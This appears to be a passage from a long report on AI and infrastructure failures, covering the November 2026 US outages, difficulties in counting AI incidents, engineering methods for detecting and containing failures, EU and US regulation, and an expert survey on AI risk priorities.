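An incident report can establish that a failure happened, but measuring how common such failures are requires counting them and deciding which ones involved AI. A series of outages in the United States in November 2026 suggested that both tasks are much harder than they sound.

### Six days in November

On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, stopped working, which also disrupted Teams, Copilot and other products. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that the email outage lasted nearly a day and left 450 million users without access.

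Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. On the day of the outage, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination of ordinary conditions would have been harmless without the defect. Because of the defect, servers stopped responding under the load, and the service automatically moved their traffic elsewhere. This was a cascading failure like the one on the four power lines. An executive had earlier blamed two bugs, one three months old and the other a day old.

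On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide after radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. It was the longest nationwide stop since September 2001, and Deutscher counts more than 12,000 cancellations.

FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a badly installed router had caused the ground stop, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through, although a flawed fibre optic line was preventing the router from configuring properly. The router then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line. The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, instead blamed an incompatibility between two types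 of router. Another new router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also had problems, so one bad installation is probably not the full explanation.

On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble reaching their accounts. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, report that the bank blamed a software bug in a hardware system on its own premises. Later that day, United Airlines delayed departures because of what it called a technology problem. Xinhua's *United Airlines says technology outage delaying flights across network resolved* (2026) adds that the affected systems included crew messaging and that the FAA traced the fault to United's own equipment.

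On Tuesday 17 November, problems began on NSANet, the network that National Security Agency (NSA) staff use to exchange classified information. The agency attributed them to "routine maintenance", according to ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not come back up as expected after technicians patched PHP, a common programming language. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports three days of disruption.

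### How unusual the week was

In the Axios article *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) gives figures from Downdetector, a website where people report faults. The site received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But it recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

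Both figures can be right, because they count different things. A fault in an email service with hundreds of millions of users produces far more reports than a longer fault in a small one. Walker's article describes the week as having the most "outages" in a year, but the total it gives is for problem reports.

Some clustering is also normal. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Axios that people "generally interpret coincidences as conspiracies". If major outages happened independently at the usual rate of five every 30 days, a five-day period would have 0.83 on average and about a 5% chance of three or more. A year contains 73 such periods, so about four would have at least three major outages by chance alone.

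However, the calculation treats all major outages as equal. There have been only three nationwide ground stops in the past 25 years, so one coming a day after a huge email failure was a bigger coincidence than two typical major outages a day apart. Chance can easily explain a cluster of outages, but it explains one this severe less well.

The individual outages are also hard to count. Users reported that Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and the payment service Zelle were down on the Monday. Chase said the problem was its own and could slow other banks' transactions only when Chase was a party to them, and Zelle's operator said its network was fully working. A single fault at Chase could therefore look like five outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, nevertheless writes that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all suffered outages that week.

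Estimates of the United outage differ just as much. Deutscher gives 30 minutes and fewer than 150 affected flights. Xinhua gives about an hour and 688 delayed flights, though the outage did not cause all of the delays. ABC News' *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026) gives more than 90 minutes. The NSA outage would have added almost nothing to a website's count of public complaints, since the public does not use the network.

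### A flood of patches

One explanation for the outages is that AI models now find security flaws so quickly that organisations have to rush out fixes. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) quotes a statement by Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, that companies and agencies were under pressure to patch flaws "immediately, often all at once". Warner's spokesperson told Forlini that botched patches had contributed to the NSA and banking outages. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the failures.

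The number of fixes has grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

If one fix in 10,000 caused an outage, a rate invented for illustration, 170 fixes a month would cause an average of 0.017 outages and 1,400 would cause 0.14. If hurried staff also tested less and the risk from each fix doubled, the average would rise to 0.28, more than 16 times the original figure. Real risk probably grows more slowly, because Microsoft delivers many fixes in one update and an organisation can test them together.

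Flaws in widely used software could also make outages coincide. Thousands of organisations learn of the same flaw on the same day, and their IT departments change their systems at once, which is also a form of herding.

Government witnesses and their critics disagreed about whether the outages were connected. Clayton told a House committee that they were "unrelated", while Representative James Walkinshaw said they were "not coincidences". These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a shared rush to patch can make all the outages more likely even if none causes another. Clayton himself cited the faster rate of patching.

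The evidence for particular outages is weaker. Stanciuc relays a report in *The Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on patches for flaws found by AI, but the report relied on three anonymous sources. Chase publicly blamed a software bug, which may or may not have come from a faulty patch. A bank may also prefer to blame necessary security work rather than poor testing.

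### Cascades and missing checks

Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software monitoring company Honeycomb, told Axios that the outages were cascading failures, "a decades-old phenomenon", and had "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". She compared them to a broken traffic light that causes queues, which push drivers into the surrounding streets until the whole area is jammed.

David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, blamed the pressure to run complex systems faster and more cheaply. "We're cutting out the cross checks, we're cutting out the tests," he told Axios. His explanation could apply equally to patching and to an upgrade unrelated to security.

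The explanations partly address different questions. Fong-Jones describes how a small fault spreads, Arora explains where some of the faults come from, and Woods explains why nobody catches them before they spread. All three could apply to the same outage, since a hurried patch could start a cascade that a proper test would have prevented. The three writers disagree about whether AI made any difference, which has to be settled separately for each outage.

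| Outage | Cause given | AI as the direct cause | Pressure to patch flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hidden defect and three ordinary conditions | None reported | None reported |
| Flights nationwide | Router installation | None reported | None reported; the work was an equipment upgrade |
| Chase | Software bug | None reported | Alleged by Warner's office and anonymous sources |
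| United | Unspecified technology problem | None reported | None reported |
| NSA | Patches to PHP | None reported | Alleged by Warner's office and anonymous sources; unknown whether AI found the flaw |

The NSA outage is the strongest case for the patching explanation, because Clayton publicly linked it to security patches. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several other sources did the same. But *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported on 18 November that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw involved.

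The explanations published since for the two largest outages mostly support Fong-Jones. Microsoft's report and Bedford's testimony both describe small faults that spread through overloaded equipment, and neither mentions AI. Woods's criticism also fits the ground stop, if Bedford is right that a technician continued an installation that was visibly going wrong. The maintenance that reduced Microsoft's capacity may have included urgent patches, but that is speculation.

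An AI system could also have caused an outage directly, by writing or making a faulty change. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on 16 November that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. Amit Shah, founder of InstaLILY AI, told Forlini about a less direct route, in which an AI tool recommends a fix without accounting for what else it will break, and the person who approves the fix cannot see which systems it affects. Neither tied this to a specific outage.

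Some commentary combined all these possibilities. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) called the disruption probably the "first true wave of unintended consequences" of powerful AI. It lists routine updates and rushed patches as causes, but also hackers who spoiled food by attacking supermarket refrigerators in Europe. Officials had found no evidence that an attack caused any of the US outages, so the refrigerator attacks are evidence of a separate problem.

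If AI-driven patching is a major cause of outages, they should become more frequent as the number of fixes rises and less frequent once it falls. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects such a peak and decline. Three major outages occurred in 30 days, which is fewer than usual, but one month is too short to test the idea.

### Counting fights between Wikipedia's bots

Even a complete record of events can mislead if those events are a poor measure of harm. A well-known example is Wikipedia bots, which make routine edits without a person approving each one. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues studied how often these bots reverted, or undid, one another's edits.

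One of the researchers described the findings in a World Economic Forum article, *Forget about 'killer robots'*. All the bots were supposed to improve the encyclopaedia, and their owners followed established rules, but nobody coordinated them. Some pairs undid each other's edits for years without anyone noticing, which the article calls an "edit war" and a massive waste of resources. Bots on the German edition worked together much more efficiently than those on the Portuguese one, which the article attributes to differences between the people who ran them. It predicts more surprises as bots gain autonomy.

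Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined the same kind of edits in context, including the short explanations that bots leave with them. They concluded that most of the supposed fights were routine and often cooperative work, which makes this a weaker example of emergent behaviour than it appears.

Suppose editors rename an article from "Aubergine" to "Eggplant", and a bot updates an old link to match. Editors later change the name back, and a second bot restores the link. The edit history now shows one bot undoing another's edit, perhaps years later, although both did what their owners wanted. If this happens to thousands of links, anyone who counts each revert as a conflict will count thousands of conflicts.

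Bots can still have real conflicts, but the number of reverts is a very poor estimate of how many. Infrastructure logs can be misleading in the same way. On a mobile network, one program may replace another's setting because the two have conflicting goals, or because traffic has changed and the new setting is better. An analyst needs to know what each program was meant to do and whether service got worse.

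### Incident databases

Two public collections try to record harm from AI more widely. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports that people submit, which its editors review and group into incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI incidents and hazards. The software can cover far more stories, but human editors are better able to notice when several articles describe the same event.

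The AI Incident Database's numbering had passed 1,400 by the time it listed the Kiro outage. The database also covers deepfakes, fraud and many other kinds of harm, so that figure doesn't measure infrastructure failures. Anyone counting only those failures would have to decide what qualifies as infrastructure (whether a shopping website does, for instance) and how much AI must have contributed to a failure.

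The second decision can greatly change the count. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes disruption of critical infrastructure to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly". If a count required an AI system to have taken the damaging action, none of the five November outages would qualify on present evidence. If it required only that AI had found the flaw people were patching, one might qualify, or two if Warner's office is right about the banks. Someone who accepted VandeHei and Allen's broad reading could count all five.

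Both collections depend heavily on the news, so they are likely to miss small failures and those in which a company does not disclose AI's role. They are also poorly suited to recording emergent behaviour, because reporters usually write about faulty products or visible disasters. Eschenbaum's evidence that batteries with shared bidding software raised Australian electricity prices came from market data; each battery kept working, and there was no outage to report.

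Publicity can also inflate the count. When the November outages began, people online quickly blamed AI agents, and stories reporting that suspicion could enter a collection of incidents drawn from news reports before anyone establishes the cause. A later correction may get much less coverage.

A rising total would also be hard to interpret without knowing how many AI agents were in use. If recorded incidents doubled while the number of agents with access to live systems grew fourfold, the average agent would be involved in half as many incidents as before, but the public would face twice as many. Neither collection records how many agents ran without trouble, so readers cannot tell from the totals whether agents have become more dangerous or are just more widely used.

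## How the behaviour is detected and contained

Operators have to guard against these failures before reliable incident counts are available. They can search a design for dangerous interactions, monitor the running system for signs of trouble, and limit the damage when something goes wrong. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from older automation, because few operators have published results for AI components.

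### Hazard analysis with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. On this view, an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, which is possible even if every part works. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. It describes four steps, illustrated here with an invented example in which a company's controller charges electric cars on a street whose transformer can carry 400 kW.

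The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Here the losses are a power cut and cars without enough charge in the morning, and the main hazard is a load above 400 kW.

Next they draw the control loops. The controller sends chargers commands to start, stop or change power. It receives each charger's power use and, once a minute, the load on the transformer. A staff member supervises the controller and can switch it off.

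In the third step they ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to check.

| Problem with the command | Example for "start charging" |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The controller never starts one of the cars, so its battery is still low in the morning |
| Given when it should not be | The controller starts cars while the transformer is near its limit |
| Given at the wrong time | The controller starts every car in the minute when the cheap tariff begins |
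| Lasts too long or ends too soon | Cars keep charging after households' morning demand has risen |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe command. The controller might start cars near the limit because a sensor has failed or a reading is out of date. It might also share the street with another company's controller. If homes are drawing 250 kW, both controllers could read 150 kW of spare capacity in the same minute and each start 20 cars at 7 kW. The cars would add 280 kW and bring the transformer's load to 530 kW, even though each controller had a correct reading and stayed within it. Giving each controller a fixed share of 75 kW would prevent the overload, as would requiring controllers to reserve capacity before using it.

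Analysts using STPA can find this scenario because they examine everything that affects the load, including equipment that is working. But they have to know that the second company exists, and a team that draws only its own control loops will miss the problem. Barrett and colleagues leave such cases out of their study, which covers a person supervising a process that contains AI and excludes effects between separate systems or among several AI agents.

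Their main addition is a table of prompts that link control failures to characteristics of AI, such as the difference in speed between an AI system and the person supervising it. They expect this difference to make errors of timing and duration particularly hard to prevent. On the charging street, someone who checked the load every five minutes could rightly decide to switch off the controller and still be too late. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They did not compare their framework with alternatives, and they acknowledge that no hazard analysis method is guaranteed to find every hazard.

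### Digital twins, staged rollouts and injected faults

A digital twin would let the two charging companies run their controllers together on a simulated street before connecting them to the real one. The test would reveal the overload only if each company supplied its software or an accurate description of it, and competitors may be reluctant to share either.

A twin also reproduces any mistake in the model it is built on. On 10 August 1996, growing oscillations broke up the grid of western North America and cut off about 7.5 million customers. When engineers later simulated the event with the standard model of that grid, the oscillations died away. Recordings from the real grid exposed the error, and engineers had to correct the model before it could reproduce the collapse.

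In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners recommend testing in stages. Operators start with simple simulations, move on to realistic test systems with real hardware, and only then continue testing on the live system.

However, a small first stage on the live system can be misleading. A pilot with 120 of the battery chargers in the earlier example would have a gain of 0.012, too small to notice, even though 12,000 of them would be unstable. Engineers would learn more by measuring the gain as the fleet grows. If it is 0.3 with 3,000 chargers and 0.6 with 6,000, they can predict that it will reach 1, where the fleet becomes unstable, at 10,000.

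Another method is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break something to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. Netflix's program Chaos Monkey, for instance, shuts down servers at random during working hours, when staff are available to respond. The result depends on which fault the engineers choose and when they inject it. The hypothetical online service in the retry example recovered from a one-second loss of capacity but not from a ten-second one. A team would wrongly conclude that the service was safe if it tested only the shorter loss, or if it tested the longer one when traffic was below 250 requests a second, as it might be at night.

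Fault injection can also cause the outage it is meant to prevent, and operators cannot test a national grid by making it collapse. It is also easy to miss combinations of faults. The AWS outage of October 2025, for example, happened only because a delayed program, a series of newer plans and a badly timed clean-up coincided.

These methods may work less well as general-purpose AI, such as large language models, spreads through infrastructure. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, and concluded that such AI is likely to make risks too complex for current assurance methods. If so, operators will depend more on detection after deployment.

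### Finding oscillations on a grid

Control rooms traditionally collect readings from the grid every few seconds, which is too slow for many oscillations. To measure a swing correctly, an instrument has to take more than two readings per cycle. The computing load in Virginia pulsed once every 2.5 seconds, so readings taken every four seconds would make it look like a swing with a ten-second cycle.

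Phasor measurement units typically take 30 to 60 readings a second and use satellite time to synchronise them across the grid. Software estimates how fast the grid is swinging and how quickly the swings die away, which engineers express as a damping ratio. At a ratio of 5%, each swing is about 73% as large as the one before, and only 4% of the original remains after ten cycles, compared with more than half at a ratio of 1%. Operators who see the damping weaken can reduce the power flowing between regions before a disturbance sets off a dangerous oscillation.

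The right response depends on the cause. If the grid itself has poor damping, reducing flows can help. If one machine is driving the oscillation, operators have to find it and disconnect it or change its settings. The two causes can look alike, as the computing load in Virginia showed. The oscillation that began at a Florida power station in January 2019 reached as far as New England and lasted about 18 minutes. Many operators could measure it but could not tell where it came from.

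### Why false alarms pile up

Anomaly detection software learns how each component normally behaves and raises an alarm when readings depart from that pattern. Its error rate can seem low but still be far too high for a large system.

A detector that checks 10,000 components once a minute makes 14.4 million checks a day. If it wrongly flags a healthy component in one of every 100,000 checks, it raises 144 false alarms a day, or about 1,000 a week. If there is one real problem a week and the detector always catches it, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems, and warn that false alarms distract staff and can lead to further mistakes.

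A less sensitive detector raises fewer alarms but also misses small changes, and emergent behaviour may consist of thousands of small changes that happen together. Such behaviour can be easier to detect in the total. Suppose the power use of each of 10,000 chargers varies randomly by about 1 kW. Most of this variation cancels out, so the total varies by only about 100 kW. If a shared signal then makes every charger draw an extra 0.05 kW, no single reading looks unusual, but the total rises by 500 kW, five times its usual variation.

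Operators have to know which components to add together, though, and the total can shift for harmless reasons. Cold weather, for example, changes thousands of readings at once, so the detector has to allow for it. The total also may not reveal a problem on one street.

### Critical slowing down

Some systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach collapse. Researchers call this critical slowing down. It is attractive as a warning sign because an analyst can look for it without knowing what will cause the collapse.

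In a simple model, a fraction a of each deviation remains at the next step, and a new random disturbance is added:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + random disturbance

As a approaches 1, successive readings become more alike. The variance of the readings, which measures how widely they spread, is 1/(1 − a²) times that of the disturbances. This ratio is 1.3 when a is 0.5, 5.3 when a is 0.9, and 50 when a is 0.99.

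Evidence from real failures is mixed. Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012) found signs of critical slowing down in measurements taken before the western North American grid broke up in 1996. Guttal and colleagues (2016) found none before major US stock market crashes, although prices had become more variable. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) warned against testing the idea only on systems known to have collapsed, because chance fluctuations before a collapse can look like a warning. An operator would also need to know how often the same pattern appears when no failure follows.

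Some of the failures described earlier would give no such warning. The online service with 800 requests a second is equally vulnerable all day, and its recovery from small disturbances does not slow down before a ten-second fault pushes it into lasting overload. The battery chargers would give a confusing warning. Each of their corrections overshoots, so a surplus follows a shortage, and successive readings become more opposed as the gain approaches 1. The variance would rise as expected, but a monitor that checked only for successive readings becoming more alike would record the opposite trend.

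### Logs and traces

Most components keep their own logs, and when a failure comes from the interaction between components, each log may show only correct behaviour. For example, if an AI agent's retries turn one task into 16 requests, the service that receives them logs 16 ordinary requests, and its log may not show that they all came from one task.

Distributed tracing solves this by attaching an identification number to the original task and passing it on with every later request. An engineer who searches for the number can see all 16 attempts in the order they happened. Tracing uses storage and computing time, so companies often keep only a sample. Google's early tracing system, Dapper, recorded about one request in a thousand. A sample works well for finding common patterns such as retry loops, but it can easily miss a rare collision.

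Tracing also works only when components send one another messages that can carry the number. The data centres in Virginia affected each other through grid voltage, and two mobile network programs may affect each other through radio interference. To reconstruct such an event, investigators have to line up separate records by time, which requires accurate clocks. After the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, investigators had great difficulty establishing the order of events because many recorders had not been synchronised.

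CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, and giving each AI system an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. This would help with a problem seen at Amazon, where AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as the engineers using them. If an agent also acts under an engineer's name, the log may not show which of them made a change.

### Trading halts

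A trading halt breaks a feedback loop by stopping everyone at once. After the flash crash of May 2010, US regulators introduced halts for individual shares. Under the current rules, a share may trade only within a price band that moves with the market. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. This gives people time to check the data and buyers time to return. A common halt also avoids the confusion of May 2010, when firms paused at different times.

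The best evidence that halts work is still a single case, the five-second pause on 6 May 2010, after which the price steadied. Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, US markets had nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds whose value depends on the prices of other securities. Traders found it hard to price these funds while some of those securities were not trading.

Traders may also rush to sell before an expected halt. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, and it closed the market early on two days in the first week. On the second of those days, trading ended within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Prices might have fallen just as far without the halt.

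Closing a market for five minutes does modest harm, unlike shutting down a power grid for that long. Online services can pause in a roughly similar way to markets by rejecting new requests until a backlog clears, which protects the service but leaves the rejected customers unserved.

### Random delays

Random delays prevent devices from acting at the same moment. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change power in response to a signal. The charger must allow the maximum delay to be raised remotely to 30 minutes, and the owner can override the delay.

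If 10,000 chargers of 7 kW each start together, demand jumps by 70 MW. With a random delay of up to ten minutes, it rises by about 7 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. After ten minutes the load is still 70 MW, so the delay protects the grid from a sudden jump but does little about a lasting peak, such as the one at 2 a.m. in the British battery trial. Chargers that help to correct the grid's frequency within seconds couldn't do so if they had to wait. They need an exemption, which means they can again act together.

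Programs that retry failed requests often add a random wait for the same reason. Marc Brooker of AWS simulated 100 programs competing to update the same record. Random waits led to fewer than half as many requests as non-random waits that grew longer after each failure. The benefit is smaller when a service is short of capacity for a long time, because the requests still arrive eventually.

### Limits on the rate of change

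A rate limit lets a component act immediately but restricts how much it can adjust in one step. If the 12,000 battery chargers could together change their draw by at most 2 MW per step, a small disturbance would still grow, because their gain is above 1, but the swings would stop growing at about 1 MW in each direction. Without the limit, they passed 60 MW. The limit would also slow the response to real emergencies. If a power station failed and the grid needed 10 MW of relief, the chargers would take five steps to provide it.

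Germany used a related measure to solve its 50.2 Hz problem. Solar plants now reduce their output by 40% for each hertz above 50.2 Hz, so at 50.3 Hz, 9 GW of solar power falls by only 4%, or 360 MW.

### Varied models

In the earlier example, 10,000 devices running the same model were all wrong 1% of the time, and each time they switched on 10 MW at the wrong moment. If the operator divided the devices equally among four models whose errors were independent, all of them would be wrong together only once in 100 million cases. But at least one group would be wrong about 4% of the time, adding at least 2.5 MW. Using several models therefore makes the worst event much rarer but smaller events more frequent, which is worthwhile if the grid can absorb 2.5 MW but not 10 MW.

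Real models are unlikely to be fully independent because developers often use similar data and methods. Even Knight and Leveson's separately written programs tended to fail together. Variety can still help, as it did when the Ohio data centre with a different counter stayed on the grid. In Australia, shared bidding software seemed to raise prices only where one supplier's share exceeded about 30%. Limiting each supplier's share might therefore be enough in some markets, though a single estimate from one country is weak evidence for a rule.

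Each additional model also gives the operator more to test, update and repair, and it increases the number of possible interactions. A varied fleet is harder to simulate, as engineers have found with data centres.

### Manual override

The obvious remedy for a misbehaving AI component is to let a person take over. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep a way of returning to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poorly the AI system must perform before they switch. AWS engineers did something similar in October 2025 when they turned off the automatic failover that was removing working capacity.

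However, people are often too slow to intervene. In the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed 27 seconds after it lost the transformer near Granada. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that simple human override is not enough, and they match four kinds of oversight to different tasks.

| Task | Role of people |
|---|---|
| Balancing a grid within milliseconds | None during operation; the AI system acts within fixed limits |
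| Predictive maintenance | Supervise and step in if necessary |
| Restoring service after a failure | Approve every major action before it happens |
| Managing a crisis | Set the goals and limits, and decide on trade-offs |

Sharma and Pursiainen give reasons for this proposal but did not test it. They acknowledge that constant alerts can overwhelm the human supervisors who are supposed to step in.

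Switching off many AI components at once can itself cause herding. If the controller for 10,000 car chargers fails and every charger falls back to its full 7 kW, a fleet drawing 14 MW could jump to 70 MW. Germany's old rule for solar plants had the same flaw. Designers therefore need a fallback that is safe when the whole fleet uses it, and devices should probably enter it gradually.

People also lose skills they seldom use. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and deciding what to do next without automation. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with AI among doctors in Poland. Before their clinics adopted AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies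 done without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Regular practice without the AI system would help more, but the operator would lose some efficiency each time.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including documentation, human oversight and monitoring after sale. AI in infrastructure falls into this class only if the provider intends it as a "safety component", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of draft European Commission guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas,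 heating and electricity.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition and postponed the duties. The infrastructure duties had been due on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

| Systems | Date the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| AI safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
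| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

A safety component is now one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. Systems used only for purposes such as automation or optimising performance do not count unless their failure would cause such danger.

This fits emergent behaviour poorly. A controller that charges cars when electricity is cheapest is an optimisation tool, and the failure of one controller may endanger nobody. On a plain reading it would not be high-risk, even though thousands of these controllers could overload a grid while all working correctly. A court or regulator might take a broader view, particularly if one company's controller managed a very large fleet.

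The rules for existing products leave a similar gap. A high-risk system put on the market before the duties apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new units of the same model. But the battery chargers became unstable only because their number rose from 8,000 to 12,000, with no change in design.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one of the aims. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which includes an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. "Indirectly" could cover many interactions between components, but "irreversible" could exclude many power outages,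 since operators usually restore power within a day.

According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a provider has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone may have died, and two if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. Under the draft guidance, however, sectors with equivalent reporting rules would use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights. Infrastructure operators would report other incidents under rules such as NIS-2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. This avoids duplicate reports but could scatter evidence about AI across authorities.

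The 2026 amendment left the main reporting article unchanged but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty to report will probably have little effect on infrastructure before December 2027. Even then, if two companies' controllers together overload a transformer, each company might argue that the other's system caused the incident.

### American guidance and forecasts

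The United States relies more on voluntary advice for AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as water treatment. The NSA (2025) announced joint guidance with CISA, an Australian agency and other partners on 3 December 2025. The guidance advises operators to ask first whether they need AI, and to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved. It says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

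Some of the guidance would reduce the risk of harmful interactions. Under the guidance, operators should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and their contracts should let them disable AI features in equipment they buy. Data should flow out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. The guidance also notes that AI can link actions more tightly and so raise the risk of cascading failure. But it mostly addresses one operator at a time, so an operator who follows all of it may still not know how a neighbouring operator's controllers will react.

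IT Brief Australia's *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power* (2026) reports a more dramatic forecast from the consultancy Gartner, which expects a misconfigured AI system to shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In Gartner's example, a model mistakes normal demand for instability and cuts power to whole regions. The article gives no probability or method for the forecast, so it is best treated as a consultancy's opinion. The example begins with a single faulty component, although the power cuts could then spread through interactions between components. Gartner's recommendations are more useful than its predicted date, and include an override restricted to authorised staff, tests on digital twins, and a quick way to undo changes.

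Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 3 December 2026) that the United States is adopting AI in infrastructure faster than it is learning to manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they still struggle to handle. They propose applying established practices for introducing new technology safely, with recommendations for federal and state governments, companies and other organisations.

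AI increasingly helps to run power and communication networks, and it needs both to operate. A power cut could therefore disable an AI system that operators need to restore the power. Korkali and colleagues' simulations of the Polish grid suggest that this mutual dependence is dangerous mainly when the loss of one side immediately disables the other. Backup power and simple local controls would make it much safer.

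Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to intervene. They want operators to act now, before changes become too difficult and expensive. Germany's experience with its solar plants partly supports this view. Correcting the fault cost an estimated €440 per plant, whereas a better rule at the start would have cost little. But the country could afford the correction and began it before the fault caused a blackout, so acting late is not always ruinous.

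## Surveys and media: attention compared with AI feelings and rebellion

Much of the public debate about AI concerns whether AI systems might have feelings or turn against people. Failures like those in power grids, cloud services and vehicle fleets can happen without either. Surveys give some idea of how much experts and the public worry about each of these, but most have no obvious category for a blackout caused by interacting machines.

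### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody adds new safeguards, then assuming that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures. Four of the 24 risk categories are most relevant to this comparison.

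| Category | What it covers | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | Chance of catastrophe with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems | 109 | 5–10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | AI that performs unreliably, especially in critical uses | 127 | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | AI that acts against human goals or values | 125 | 9% |
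| AI welfare and rights | The treatment of AI systems that might be sentient | 48 | Not comparable |

The two ranges follow from the overall results. With practical safeguards in place, the experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five, none of them in this table, stayed above 10%. So, given those safeguards, they saw the danger from interacting or unreliable AI systems as roughly similar to that from misaligned ones.

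None of the four was among the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming no one adds safeguards. The five were dangerous capabilities (such as skill at deception or weapons design), competition between AI developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

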